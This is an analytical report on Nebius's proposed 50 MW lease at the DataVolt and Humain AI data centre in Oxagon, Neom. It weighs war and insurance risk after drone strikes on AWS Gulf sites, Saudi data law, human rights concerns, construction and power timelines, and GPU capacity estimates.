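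- **1–2 March:** Drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. AWS at first spoke only of falling "objects" that had caused a fire, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* recounts, and attributed the damage to drones a day later. In Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), the company warned that recovery would be "prolonged".
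- **24 March:** AWS confirmed a further disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks, and said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).
- **April:** The failure of a second group of data centres in Bahrain took the whole AWS region offline.
- **15 September:** AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, as Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported. Most customers had moved out by then.

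AWS's precautions were designed for accidents and worked poorly in a war. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that back each other up if one has a fire or loses power. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at the same time, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain was more than its system could withstand. Oxagon would offer Nebius even less protection, since the first 100 MW is a single project on one campus. Customers there would need a backup in another country.

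Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to establish what part data centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. This is a worrying precedent for any data centre that uses American chips. Nebius is a Dutch company, but S&P Global counts Meta and Microsoft among its largest customers, and an attacker might target the servers regardless of who owns them.

AWS says it remains committed to its customers in the UAE and Bahrain, is replacing equipment in the UAE and will report on Bahrain in early 2027. But it has also asked customers to keep moving to other locations, according to CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*, and Nebius's own customers would take that into account. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* is stronger than AWS's own wording. *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still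 Not Restored* (Dalatey, 2026) reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data centre and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. DataVolt has not announced similar protection for Oxagon, and adding it now would cost money and probably cause delays.

Oxagon is less exposed to attack from Iran than Bahrain or the UAE. It is more than 1,100 km from the nearest Iranian territory, while both of those countries lie within about 250 km. The distance gives air defences more time to react and puts the campus beyond the reach of short-range weapons. But Iran has drones and missiles that can reach Oxagon, and so do the Houthis in Yemen, who have fired repeatedly at the Israeli port of Eilat, a little over 200 km further north. The risk of an attack in any one year is probably low, though a precise figure would be hard to defend.

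Insurers generally want data centre business. Intelligent Insurer's *Data centres* (2026) presented data centres as the biggest new opportunity for reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy special cover, which the insurer can often cancel or reprice at short notice when fighting starts. In a colocation deal, DataVolt and Humain would insure the building, and Nebius would insure its computers, which usually cost several times as much.

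Suppose the computers for a full 50 MW cost $1.5 billion and war-risk insurance cost 1% of their value a year. Nebius would pay $15 million a year for the insurance, more than the $11 million it would save on electricity compared with Finland. Both the value and the rate are assumptions, but they show how easily the cost of insurance could cancel Oxagon's main measurable advantage. If Nebius could not get insurance, lenders might refuse to finance chips for the site.

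### Data held under Saudi law

A foreign customer's data would come under Saudi jurisdiction as soon as it reached Oxagon. The kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law, enforced since September 2024, applies to all personal data processed in the country, including foreigners' data. It sets conditions for sending such data abroad again and makes exceptions for security and judicial purposes. ABI Research warns that reliance on Gulf computing raises questions of sovereignty for Europe, Africa and South-East Asia.

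Saudi Arabia has no EU adequacy decision, so a European customer that sends personal data there normally needs special contract terms and an assessment of whether Saudi law undermines them. Choosing Finland or France avoids this work. Nebius is also subject to EU data law through its Dutch base, so it could receive a Saudi order for data that EU law forbids it to hand over.

Saudi Arabia has recognised the problem, and in April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create "data embassies". In some versions of these, a foreign customer's data would remain under the law of a designated foreign country even though the servers were in Saudi Arabia. That could remove much of the objection, but it would depend on the final law, on agreements between governments and on whether foreign customers trusted Saudi courts to respect them. Nebius and Humain have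 not announced that the Nebius capacity would have this status.

Nebius can reduce the exposure by choosing which work to run there. Training a model on public text or running simulations need not involve personal data. Customers may still worry about their model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which can be worth far more than the computers. Encryption protects data in storage and, on recent chips, during processing, but customers would still have to trust the whole system. US security conditions on exported chips might also help.

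### Human rights objections

The first objection to Neom is that Saudi authorities evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from villages in the area. In April 2020, security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had refused to leave and had posted videos criticising the evictions. The authorities said he had fired first. In October 2022, a court sentenced three other members of the tribe to death, and UN experts protested in May 2023. The Saudi government said that the men were guilty of terrorism and that displaced residents received compensation.

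Surveillance is a more direct concern for a cloud company. In August 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent and passing on information about users who had criticised the Saudi government. Saudi courts have given long prison sentences for social media posts. Someone who stored private messages or political material at Oxagon would have reason to fear legal demands for the data and pressure on staff to hand it over.

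Google faced this argument when it planned a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. In 2021 Human Rights Watch and dozens of other groups asked it to stop until it could show how it would prevent abuses. Google replied that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on the findings, but it did not publish them. It opened the region in November 2023. Nebius does not seem to have publicly answered such objections about Oxagon.

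The Google case suggests that criticism alone will not stop Nebius, but criticism can still affect which customers use the site. A European public body or a company with strict purchasing rules might refuse, while a firm training a model on public data might not mind. Nebius could offer Oxagon as one of many locations and let customers choose, though it would then need enough willing customers to fill the site.

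### What the choice of 50 MW suggests

Nebius's leases in Israel are the best clue to how it weighs physical danger. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in March 2026, yet in November Nebius leased another 134 MW there from Mega Or. Its three Israeli contracts with that company total 222 MW, more than four times the 50 MW maximum at Oxagon. The risk of attack therefore does not rule out a country for Nebius, at least where it knows the landlord and has customers who pay in advance.

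Nebius probably wants to try Oxagon without depending on it. Only about 1% of its contracted power is at stake, so it could absorb the loss if the site opened late or a customer refused to use it. If the site opened on time, Nebius would have capacity in a year when it expects to be short, and a relationship that might lead to more. The preliminary agreement fits this reading because it leaves Nebius free to wait.

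The size is weak evidence, though. Fifty megawatts is half the capacity now under construction at Oxagon, and Humain may not have wanted to promise one customer more. Nebius also took 50 MW from AIB in the United States, where none of the Saudi risks apply, so the figure may just be a convenient size for a new site. An option on the other 50 MW, or on part of the next 260 MW, would be a clearer sign that Nebius regarded Saudi Arabia as a main location.

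## Building and powering the first 100 MW at Oxagon

DataVolt and Humain broke ground on the first 100 MW at Oxagon on 31 August 2026. Neom had been trying to attract data centres since October 2021, when it announced a $500 million joint venture with the Saudi company Ezditek to build and run them at Oxagon, according to DatacenterDynamics (2025). Neom's technology subsidiary, Tonomus, opened an 18,000-square-metre data centre in July 2023, so DataVolt's would not be Neom's first, although Martin described it that way. It would be the first there built for AI on this scale.

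### How the plan changed

Neom and DataVolt signed their agreement on 10 February 2025. The campus would eventually reach 1.5 GW, and DataVolt would initially invest $5 billion. Press accounts differ on how much of the capacity was due by 2028. MEES and MEED treated the whole 1.5 GW as the first phase, while DatacenterDynamics reported 300 MW.

The original statement supports the smaller figure. NEOM (2025) said the $5 billion would fund phase one, due to be operational by 2028, and gave 1.5 GW only as the size of the whole "factory". It did not give a size for phase one, but Oxagon's executive director, Howard Wu, put it at 300 MW in an interview at the same conference, published in Arab News' *Oxagon to host one of the world’s largest AI data centers* (2025). The budget also fits the smaller figure, because $5 billion spread over 1.5 GW would be $3.3 million per megawatt, a third of what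 DataVolt now expects to spend.

The capacity planned for 2028 has therefore fallen from 300 MW, not 1.5 GW, to 100 MW. Meanwhile, the planned first phase has grown to 360 MW, but DataVolt has given no date for the other 260 MW.

The start of work also seems to have slipped. According to MEED Projects' *DataVolt/ NEOM*, DataVolt was evaluating bids for the main contract in January 2026, including those from the Indian contractors Larsen & Toubro and Sterling & Wilson, and expected to choose within a month. Groundbreaking came more than seven months later, and DataVolt does not appear to have named the winner. Humain's arrival may explain some of the gap. Middle East AI News thought the expanded partnership with Humain had in effect replaced the original $5 billion deal, and a new partner would have had reason to review the design and the bids.

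The four capacity figures fit inside one another, so each row below includes the rows above it.

| Capacity | What it covers | Status | Grid demand at a PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | The most that Nebius would take | Preliminary agreement | 70 MW |
| 100 MW | The first project by Humain and DataVolt | Under construction | 140 MW |
| 360 MW | The first phase of the campus | 260 MW not started | 504 MW |
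| 1,500 MW | The whole campus | Long-term plan | 2,100 MW |

The last column assumes that all four figures are IT load. MEED Projects lists the 1.5 GW as IT load, but Wu spoke of 300 MW "on a site-wide level" and went on to discuss cooling, which sounds more like total power. DataVolt has not said whether it means IT load or total power.

### Whether capacity can arrive in late 2027

The companies gave three different dates within eight weeks. In August they expected the first 100 MW to be available in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW of a 360MW AI* (2026). A week later DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin the target was about October 2027. Under the October announcement, phases would start in the fourth quarter of 2027, 13 to 16 months after groundbreaking.

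The August and October dates are compatible if the site opens in phases. One small hall in December 2027 would satisfy the October announcement, and the rest could follow in 2028. Nanda's date is harder to reconcile with these because it covers the whole 100 MW. Nanda may have meant the end of construction, with testing and the arrival of computers still to come. If not, the chief executive gave a more optimistic date than the joint statement of a week earlier. It is best to assume that Nebius will get its full 50 MW in 2028, with late 2027 as the target for a first hall.

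Nanda also said the timeline would make this the fastest-built facility of its kind in the world, but other developers have already built faster, under easier conditions.

| Project | Size | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus in Memphis, first stage | 100,000 GPUs, about 150 MW | 4 months | Existing factory building, with gas turbines brought in for power |
| Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, first two buildings | About 200 MW | 12–15 months | New buildings in a region with plenty of contractors |
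| Nebius's expansion at Mäntsälä, Finland | 50 MW | About 15 months (planned) | Existing campus with a working grid connection |
| Nebius's site in Vineland, New Jersey | 300 MW | About two years or more for the later stages | New campus, delayed |

Converge Digest reported plans to expand the Mäntsälä site in Finland from 25 to 75 MW by early 2026 and to have the first 100 MW in New Jersey ready by summer 2025. Abilene is the most encouraging case for Oxagon, since Crusoe started with empty land and had computers running within the time DataVolt has allowed itself. But Crusoe built in Texas, where it could hire crews and buy equipment from an established industry.

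A new data centre of around 100 MW commonly takes 18 to 30 months from groundbreaking, which at Oxagon would mean between February 2028 and February 2029. The target of 13 to 16 months is possible for a first hall if DataVolt ordered the main electrical equipment before it broke ground.

### The work, stage by stage

The times below are typical of large projects and overlap heavily. Contractors pour foundations while factories build the transformers, for instance.

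| Stage | Typical time | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and foundations | 3–5 months | Unexpected soil or groundwater |
| Grid connection | 1–3 years | Permits, or work needed elsewhere on the network |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years from order | Few factories, with full order books |
| Switchgear and backup generators | 1–2 years from order | The same shortage |
| Cooling plant | 6–12 months from order | Changes to the design when the customer chooses its chips |
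| Fit-out of a hall | 4–8 months | Too few electricians and pipefitters, or late equipment |
| Testing | 2–4 months | Faults in the control systems, or no permanent power |

Oxagon has already zoned the land for industry, which removes one common source of delay. But salt in the coastal soil and shallow groundwater corrodes steel and weakens ordinary concrete, so engineers need to test the ground thoroughly and use resistant materials. Saudi contractors are familiar with these problems, which should add weeks rather than years to the schedule. Commercial satellite images would be a better sign of progress than a groundbreaking ceremony, because the site may need months of levelling before any foundations appear.

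**Grid connection.** The site needs a new substation and high-voltage lines connecting it to Neom's network. Oxagon has few large users competing for power, so the developer is less likely than at many European sites to have to wait while the utility strengthens distant lines. Cutbacks elsewhere in Neom may also have left spare network capacity or equipment on order. Neither Neom nor DataVolt has announced a connection date, which is the largest unknown in the construction timetable.

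A large transformer lowers the grid's voltage to a level the site can distribute. Switchgear, made up of switches and circuit breakers, directs the current and cuts it off when something fails. Buyers in the United States waited an average of about 128 weeks for large transformers in 2025. If DataVolt had ordered one on the day it broke ground and faced the same wait, the transformer would arrive in February 2029.

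Developers can get around long waits for electrical equipment by reserving places in a factory's schedule before they have a project, buying a unit from a cancelled project, or connecting the first hall to an existing substation. Nanda told Martin that DataVolt's infrastructure would use no Chinese components, technology or supply chain. That should help with US export permission, but it rules out manufacturers that often deliver equipment sooner than Western ones, and most of the world's suppliers of large batteries.

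**Cooling.** The chips in a modern AI system produce too much heat for air alone to remove. Pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, and the warmed liquid passes its heat to a second circuit that carries it out of the building. Outside, chillers or cooling towers release the heat into the air, or a heat exchanger transfers it to seawater.

Seawater could cool the chips at Oxagon for most of the year without chillers, because the northern Red Sea reaches about 28°C in summer and Nvidia has designed its Vera Rubin systems to accept cooling water at up to 45°C. This would bring the PUE well below 1.4. A seawater system would require intake pipes and pumps, protection against corrosion and marine growth, and an environmental assessment of nearby coral. All of that would be hard to complete by late 2027, so the first hall may open with conventional chillers.

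LG Electronics, which signed the preliminary cooling agreement with DataVolt, can supply chillers. Equipment shipped from South Korea would have to pass Yemen or take a couple of weeks longer to go around Africa. Being able to land heavy machinery at Oxagon's own port partly makes up for this.

Rack power density may be a bigger problem. MEED Projects gave a figure of 50 kW per rack in January 2026, but a full rack of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra system draws more than 130 kW. If 50 kW was the limit per rack, not an average, the halls would need larger pipes, heavier power cables and probably stronger floors before Nebius could install such systems. DataVolt has had time to revise the design since Humain joined, and the August announcement promised a "high-density" facility.

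Fit-out covers the power distribution, batteries, pipes, network cables and controls inside each hall. It needs the most skilled labour, and at Neom most of the workers have to live in camps. It also depends on Nebius, because the last part of the cooling and power system has to match Nebius's racks. DataVolt can build to a general design and adjust it later, but the longer Nebius takes to sign, the more rework DataVolt risks.

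The schedule is tight. To hand over a hall on 31 December 2027, DataVolt would have to start five months of fit-out around the beginning of May and three months of testing around the beginning of October. The hall would need a roof by the start of fit-out, eight months after groundbreaking, and the switchgear would have to arrive by about June. Switchgear takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, so DataVolt would have had to order it between December 2025 and June 2026.

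DataVolt may have already placed its large orders, but developers do not usually place them all before their loans are in place, and in September 2026 Nanda said only that the company was close to securing financing for the first facility. Vision Invest, DataVolt's parent, could have paid for some of the orders early. If it did not, the first hall is more likely to open in mid-2028 than at the end of 2027.

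### Where the electricity would come from

Neom hoped in 2025 that renewable energy would supply the entire campus, but the August 2026 announcement said only that the facility was expected to "integrate renewable energy sources". MEES reported that Neom would at first rely on the Saudi national grid, which runs mostly on oil and gas. A new 3 GW link to that grid was due to open in 2027. It uses high-voltage direct current (HVDC), which loses less power over long distances than ordinary lines do.

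The link's capacity is more than 20 times the 140 MW needed for the first project. A delay to the link would not necessarily delay the data centre, because the national grid already served the area's port and towns before Neom existed. It is unclear whether the existing lines have 140 MW to spare.

A joint venture of Neom, Acwa Power and the American company Air Products built Neom's large wind and solar plants, with a planned capacity of up to 4 GW, to make hydrogen at Oxagon. The venture reported in early 2025 that the project as a whole was 80% complete and that it expected to produce the first ammonia, the form in which it will export the hydrogen, in 2027. Using the plants' electricity for computers would leave less for hydrogen. Neom might accept that if the hydrogen sold poorly, but it would need the agreement of its partners and their lenders. Otherwise the campus needs new plants,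 and neither Neom nor DataVolt has announced any specifically for it.

The size of those plants follows from the data centre's consumption. With 100 MW of IT load in constant use and a PUE of 1.4, a year's electricity is:

100 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours = 1,226,400 MWh, or about 1.2 terawatt-hours

Real consumption would be somewhat lower, because the computers do not always run at full power. Solar panels that follow the sun in north-west Saudi Arabia produce on average about 28% of their maximum output over a year, counting the nights. To generate as much as the data centre uses, they would need a capacity of:

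140 MW ÷ 0.28 = 500 MW

That is five times the IT load, and the panels would cover around 10 square kilometres. At that ratio, the 360 MW phase would need 1,800 MW of panels and the full campus 7,500 MW, which is more than three times the solar capacity of the hydrogen project.

Even with 500 MW of panels, the data centre would have no solar power at night. Running it for 14 hours without useful sunlight would take a 1,960 MWh battery, which is very large by present standards. Wind often blows after dark, so it would reduce the storage needed, and the national grid could cover the rest.

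The requirements for "net zero" therefore depend on how DataVolt counts. Under the easier version, DataVolt would buy or build enough renewable generation to match its total consumption over a year, exporting the surplus at midday and drawing on gas and oil plants at night. Under the stricter version, it would match its consumption every hour, which would require wind, batteries and a lot of spare capacity. NEOM said the campus would "operate at net zero", so the target presumably excludes emissions from making the concrete and the chips in either case. If the first 100 MW ran entirely on the Saudi grid, it would emit roughly 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

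If the renewable plants start late, the computers could still run on the national grid, though the delay would embarrass Neom and might put off customers with climate targets. Relying on the grid is an advantage for delivery by 2028, because DataVolt does not have to wait for another large construction project.

The campus also needs backup power for when the grid fails. MEED Projects describes large batteries and gas turbines that could run on hydrogen, with enough energy for about 48 hours. For the first 100 MW at full load, that would be 6,720 MWh. Batteries would probably cover the first minutes or hours, and the turbines would take over in longer failures. Turbines are in short supply worldwide, partly because other data centres are buying them, so DataVolt may have to start with diesel generators.

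### The delivery record

DatacenterDynamics described Neom in 2025 as "well behind the original schedule", though some buildings had opened. The best-known example is The Line, a city planned as two parallel walls 170 km long. Neom at first expected 1.5 million people to live there by 2030. By 2024 planners had reportedly reduced that to fewer than 300,000, and in 2025 much of the work stopped. Trojena, Neom's mountain resort, was to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, but the organisers moved them to Almaty, Kazakhstan.

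These are poor comparisons for a data centre, which is a standard industrial building with paying customers elsewhere in the world. The hydrogen plant is a better one because it is at Oxagon, and private companies designed, financed and built it with Neom as a partner. When Air Products announced the plant in 2020, production was due to begin in 2025, but the expected date later moved to 2027. Industrial projects at Oxagon can get built, but the largest so far is about two years late. A data centre is simpler than the world's largest green hydrogen plant, so a delay of that length would be surprising.

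Neom's reduced ambitions probably help the project. With The Line in doubt, Neom needs industries to justify the ports, roads and power lines it has already built, and it has turned increasingly to data centres. The campus should therefore get priority for permits and grid capacity. Saudi Arabia might still fund other sites first, since MEED reports that Humain issued a tender in May 2026 for infrastructure at a separate 6 GW campus in east Riyadh.

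DataVolt has much less of a record. The announcement of its partnership with Humain, published on Zawya, credited it with "proven expertise in designing, constructing, and operating complex infrastructure". But its 12 MW data centre in Tashkent, the capital of Uzbekistan, was still under way in June 2026 and due to open late in the year, according to CairoScene's *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre*. If it opens on time, it will be the first real evidence that DataVolt can complete a project, though the first project at Oxagon is more than eight times as large. Nanda was previously chief financial officer and chief investment officer at Acwa Power, experience that is more useful for raising loans than for managing construction.

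Nebius's experience with other landlords is also discouraging. In August 2026 the investment firm DA Davidson cut its price target for Nebius shares from $250 to $175 because of construction delays at Vineland (Prior, 2026). By November the later stages in New Jersey and some other rented capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027. *Bauverzug* (2026), a German investor report, attributes this to missing power connections. Nebius's management stressed that the related customer contracts remained in force, according to ServerNews, so the delays seem to have postponed revenue but not lost those customers.

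At both the New Jersey site and Oxagon, Nebius depends on another company to finish the building and get it connected. If that can go wrong in the United States, with a landlord Nebius already knows, it can easily go wrong at a new Saudi site. A six-month delay would move the first hall at Oxagon from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Nebius would miss its date even though DataVolt and Humain would still be on the schedule they announced in August.

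## Humain's expanded Nvidia order and how many chips 50 MW can hold

Nebius can't earn revenue from a finished hall at Oxagon until someone installs GPUs in it. Humain's other announcement of 22 October, for up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, included both chip numbers and megawatts, so it can help estimate how many GPUs would fit. Humain intends all 84 MW for users other than Nebius.

### What Humain announced

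The roughly 27,000 GPUs in the expansion would come from two successive Nvidia generations. Humain plans to begin with HGX B300 servers, which each contain eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Vera Rubin, the next generation, would follow in 2027. The first three rows below show the breakdown that The National reported and EconoTimes summarised. The last row shows Nebius's separate agreement.

| Capacity | Power | GPUs | Planned date | Status |
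|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B300 | 14 MW | About 6,000 | From the fourth quarter of 2026 | Planned, no contract published |
| Vera Rubin for an unnamed US customer | 50 MW | About 15,000 | June 2027 | Awaiting final agreements |
| Vera Rubin for Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 | Awaiting final agreements |
| Nebius at Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | Undisclosed | From the fourth quarter of 2027 | Preliminary framework |

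The National gave a single figure of 21,000 GPUs for both Vera Rubin projects, which the table divides in proportion to their power.

"Planned expansion" would describe most of this more accurately than "order." The two Vera Rubin projects make up five-sixths of the total and still depend on final agreements and deployment plans. Humain published no contract value, financing terms or precise dates, and the 84 MW figure, like Nebius's 50 MW, is a maximum.

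The HGX B300 part is more certain because it is small, its start date has arrived, and Humain already runs the same type of system. Humain also signed $667 million of loans in November that cover GPU purchases, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies put the GPU loan at about 25 MW of IT load, enough for all 14 MW of HGX B300, but nobody has specified which chips the loan will pay for.

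Much of the expansion was probably not new. Humain had launched its Nvidia-based cloud on 1 September with 1.1 MW running and a plan to reach 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. The planned increase matches two of the October figures exactly:

35.1 MW − 1.1 MW = 34 MW = 14 MW + 20 MW

Humain most likely announced the same 34 MW twice, seven weeks apart. If so, the only addition in October was the 50 MW for the US customer, which is the largest of the parts that still need a final agreement.

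### The unnamed US customer

The dates and descriptions suggest that this customer is not Nebius. The US customer would receive Vera Rubin systems in June 2027, while Nebius would take data centre capacity from the fourth quarter, and no chip type has been announced for it. Humain also named Nebius in one announcement, so it had no obvious reason to withhold the name in the other.

Humain has not named a site for the US customer's chips, but they would probably be in Saudi Arabia. Humain's Tareq Amin told The National that the company was working to "bring the next generations of Nvidia-accelerated computing into Saudi Arabia". He was describing the expansion as a whole, though, and Humain's plans with Nvidia have included sites in the United States since November 2025, so the chips could still go there.

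Oxagon is almost certainly ruled out, because June 2027 is only ten months after groundbreaking there and even the most optimistic schedule has the first capacity arriving months later. Riyadh and Dammam are better candidates. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that Humain had begun building data centres in both cities, with up to 100 MW due in the second quarter of 2026. Nexithon Technologies also mentions that Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi company, has had its Humain data centre contract expanded from 50 MW to 250 MW. Humain has other buildings under way that could take 50 MW of chips, but it is unclear whether any will be ready by June.

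The customer's identity is unclear. xAI and AWS are candidates, given their 2025 announcements with Humain. Together AI, an American neocloud, is also possible. The business site Sharikat Mubasher, which published Ismail's article, reported in August 2026 that Together AI and Humain would build a 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. Luma AI is less likely because its planned data centre involves AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

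The US project uses up the part of Humain's expanded order that might otherwise have been meant for Oxagon. To supply Nebius with chips, Humain would need another purchase of about the same size, and it has announced none, which is further evidence that Nebius would bring its own. The project will also show whether Humain can get 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems running in Saudi Arabia, several months before Nebius needs the same thing. A delay in June 2027 would be a bad sign for Oxagon if it were caused by export permission or a shortage of skilled installers, but a late building in Riyadh would be little evidence that DataVolt's building will be late too.

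### From megawatts to GPUs

Humain's figures give the power needed for each GPU:

- HGX B300: 14 MW ÷ 6,000 GPUs = 2.3 kW per GPU
- Vera Rubin: 70 MW ÷ 21,000 GPUs = 3.3 kW per GPU

At the Vera Rubin figure, Nebius's full share would hold:

50,000 kW ÷ 3.33 kW = about 15,000 GPUs

A Vera Rubin rack contains 72 GPUs, so 50 MW would hold about 15,000 GPUs in 208 racks. A first phase of 10 MW would hold about 3,000 GPUs in 42 racks.

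The power per GPU is well above the rating of the Rubin chip itself, which is roughly 1.8 to 2.3 kW depending on how hard the operator runs it. The rest goes to the equipment around the chip. HPE (2026), which builds these racks for neoclouds, lists 36 general-purpose processors alongside the 72 GPUs, Nvidia's NVLink connections between the GPUs, and network cards that link the rack to others. Some power is also lost as heat when the rack converts its supply to the low voltage that chips need. A whole rack draws about 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU. Storage, the main network switches and the servers that manage the cluster are in other racks and account for the remainder.

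Humain has not said whether its megawatts mean IT load or total power, but judging by these rack figures, it probably means IT load. If the 70 MW included cooling at a PUE of 1.4, only 2.4 kW per GPU would reach the computers, too little even for a rack at the lower setting. At a PUE of 1.2, it would be 2.8 kW, which is just about possible.

Other Vera Rubin projects give a range. In the table, the last column applies each project's ratio to 50 MW.

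| Project | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU | GPUs in 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's two Vera Rubin projects | 70 MW | 21,000 | 3.3 kW | 15,000 |
| Nscale's planned campus for Microsoft, West Virginia | 1,350 MW | 430,000 | 3.1 kW | 15,900 |
| Noetra's planned national AI facility, Japan | 140 MW | 27,500 | 5.1 kW | 9,800 |

The American figures come from The Next Web (2026) and agree closely with Humain's. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) gives the Japanese figures, which show so much more power per GPU that the 140 MW probably covers the whole site, including cooling and perhaps room for growth. The Oxagon figure is ambiguous in the same way. If Nebius's 50 MW is total power, the 36 MW left for computers would hold only about 10,700 GPUs.

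How many GPUs fit in 50 MW also depends on the type of work. For inference, or running finished AI models, Nvidia now offers Vera Rubin with a separate accelerator, Groq 3 LPX. According to Mitchell's *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (2026), the combination has been in full production since August. If Nebius installed these accelerators at Oxagon, they would use some of the 50 MW, leaving power for fewer GPUs.

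### Which generation Nebius would install

Vera Rubin is the natural choice for a hall that opens at the end of 2027. Nvidia lists Nebius among the first cloud companies with Vera Rubin racks running, so Nebius's engineers will have more than a year's experience with them by then. Supply should not be a great obstacle, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin in July (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*), and 208 racks would be a modest purchase for a company of Nebius's size.

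The later phases are harder to predict because they may open in 2028, when another generation could be on sale. Nvidia's next system, Rubin Ultra, uses a new rack called Kyber. Nvidia had planned it for 2027, but Shilov reported rumours of a delay to 2028, which Huang did not address.

Kyber would change the number of GPUs in 50 MW, partly because Nvidia has changed how it counts them. NVIDIA described a Kyber rack as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, a figure that counts each piece of silicon separately. Nvidia now counts packages, the finished units that go into a server, and by that method the rack has 144. When it changed methods, it also renamed the current Vera Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72 without removing a single chip. At the 600 kW per rack that Nvidia first suggested for Kyber, the calculation is:

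50,000 kW ÷ 600 kW = 83 racks

Those racks would contain about 12,000 GPUs by the new counting method or 48,000 by the old one, so any future GPU count for Oxagon will mean little unless the announcement also specifies the system.

More GPUs per megawatt would not necessarily mean more computing. Fifty megawatts would power about 21,400 GPUs in HGX B300 systems, compared with 15,000 for Vera Rubin, but Vera Rubin chips do much more work for the same power. NVIDIA cites a CoreWeave test in which Vera Rubin produced ten times as much output per megawatt as the earlier Grace Blackwell racks. The typical gain is probably smaller, because the test used only one AI model and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, chose to publicise it.

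The building may limit Nebius's choice of racks more than Nvidia's timetable does. In January 2026, MEED Projects listed DataVolt's design at 50 kW a rack. A Vera Rubin rack draws about four times that, and a Kyber rack would draw twelve times that. Kyber also needs a different electrical supply, 800 volts DC. If Nebius wants the option of using Kyber in 2028, it has to tell DataVolt before contractors fit out the later halls.

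### Humain's earlier plans and what it has installed

Humain's targets for Nvidia chips have grown much faster than its installations. In May 2025 it planned up to 500 MW of Nvidia-based data centres over five years, with several hundred thousand GPUs. NVIDIA announced that the first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, which combine Blackwell Ultra GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. That November, Humain raised the plan to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years and added US sites, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. At 2.3 to 3.3 kW each, 600,000 GPUs would need 1.4 to 2 GW.

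The 1.1 MW running in September 2026 is enough for about 470 GPUs. The first 18,000 GB300 chips would need more than 32 MW, so the 1.1 MW cannot include them, and Humain does not appear to have announced that they are running anywhere else. It also does not seem to have reported by early December that any of the 14 MW of HGX B300 had entered service, although the quarter in which it planned to begin was nearly over.

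Export controls and purchases from other suppliers explain some of the shortfall. Humain could not import Nvidia's chips freely before November 2025, when the US Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune also listed plans for 500 MW of AMD chips and 200 MW from Qualcomm. By September 2026 Humain had AMD systems serving customers and was moving some of Adobe's work onto Qualcomm accelerators, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The 1.1 MW therefore understates what Humain operates in total, but it is still a very small base from which to install 84 MW within a year.

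Humain said its cloud was more than 90% in use at launch, which Middle East AI News took as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. The figure amounts to about 1 MW of demand, some of it from a government ministry, so it is little help in judging whether foreign companies would fill tens of megawatts.

EconoTimes noted that Humain had not said whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets. It probably does, because the 2025 figures were ceilings for Humain's whole programme with Nvidia, and Ismail describes the cloud, which would receive 34 of the 84 MW, as part of the same strategy. If so, the expansion would provide 17% of the 500 MW and 4.5% of the 600,000 GPUs. Even if everything arrived on time, Humain would have about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs in these projects in August 2027 and 15 months left to install the other 570,000, so the 600,000 figure isn't useful for judging Oxagon.

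### How 50 MW compares with a frontier cluster

A Rubin GPU can do roughly four to nine times as many calculations a second as an Nvidia H100, depending on the numerical precision. The 15,000 Rubin GPUs that 50 MW could hold would therefore match 60,000 to 130,000 H100s. The first stage of xAI's Colossus, built in 2024, had 100,000 H100s and used three times as much power.

Another way to judge the size is to ask how long the cluster would take to repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Outside estimates put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each Rubin GPU can do 4 × 10¹⁵ a second at the precision commonly used for training then, and the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum:

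15,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ = about 830,000 seconds, or 10 days

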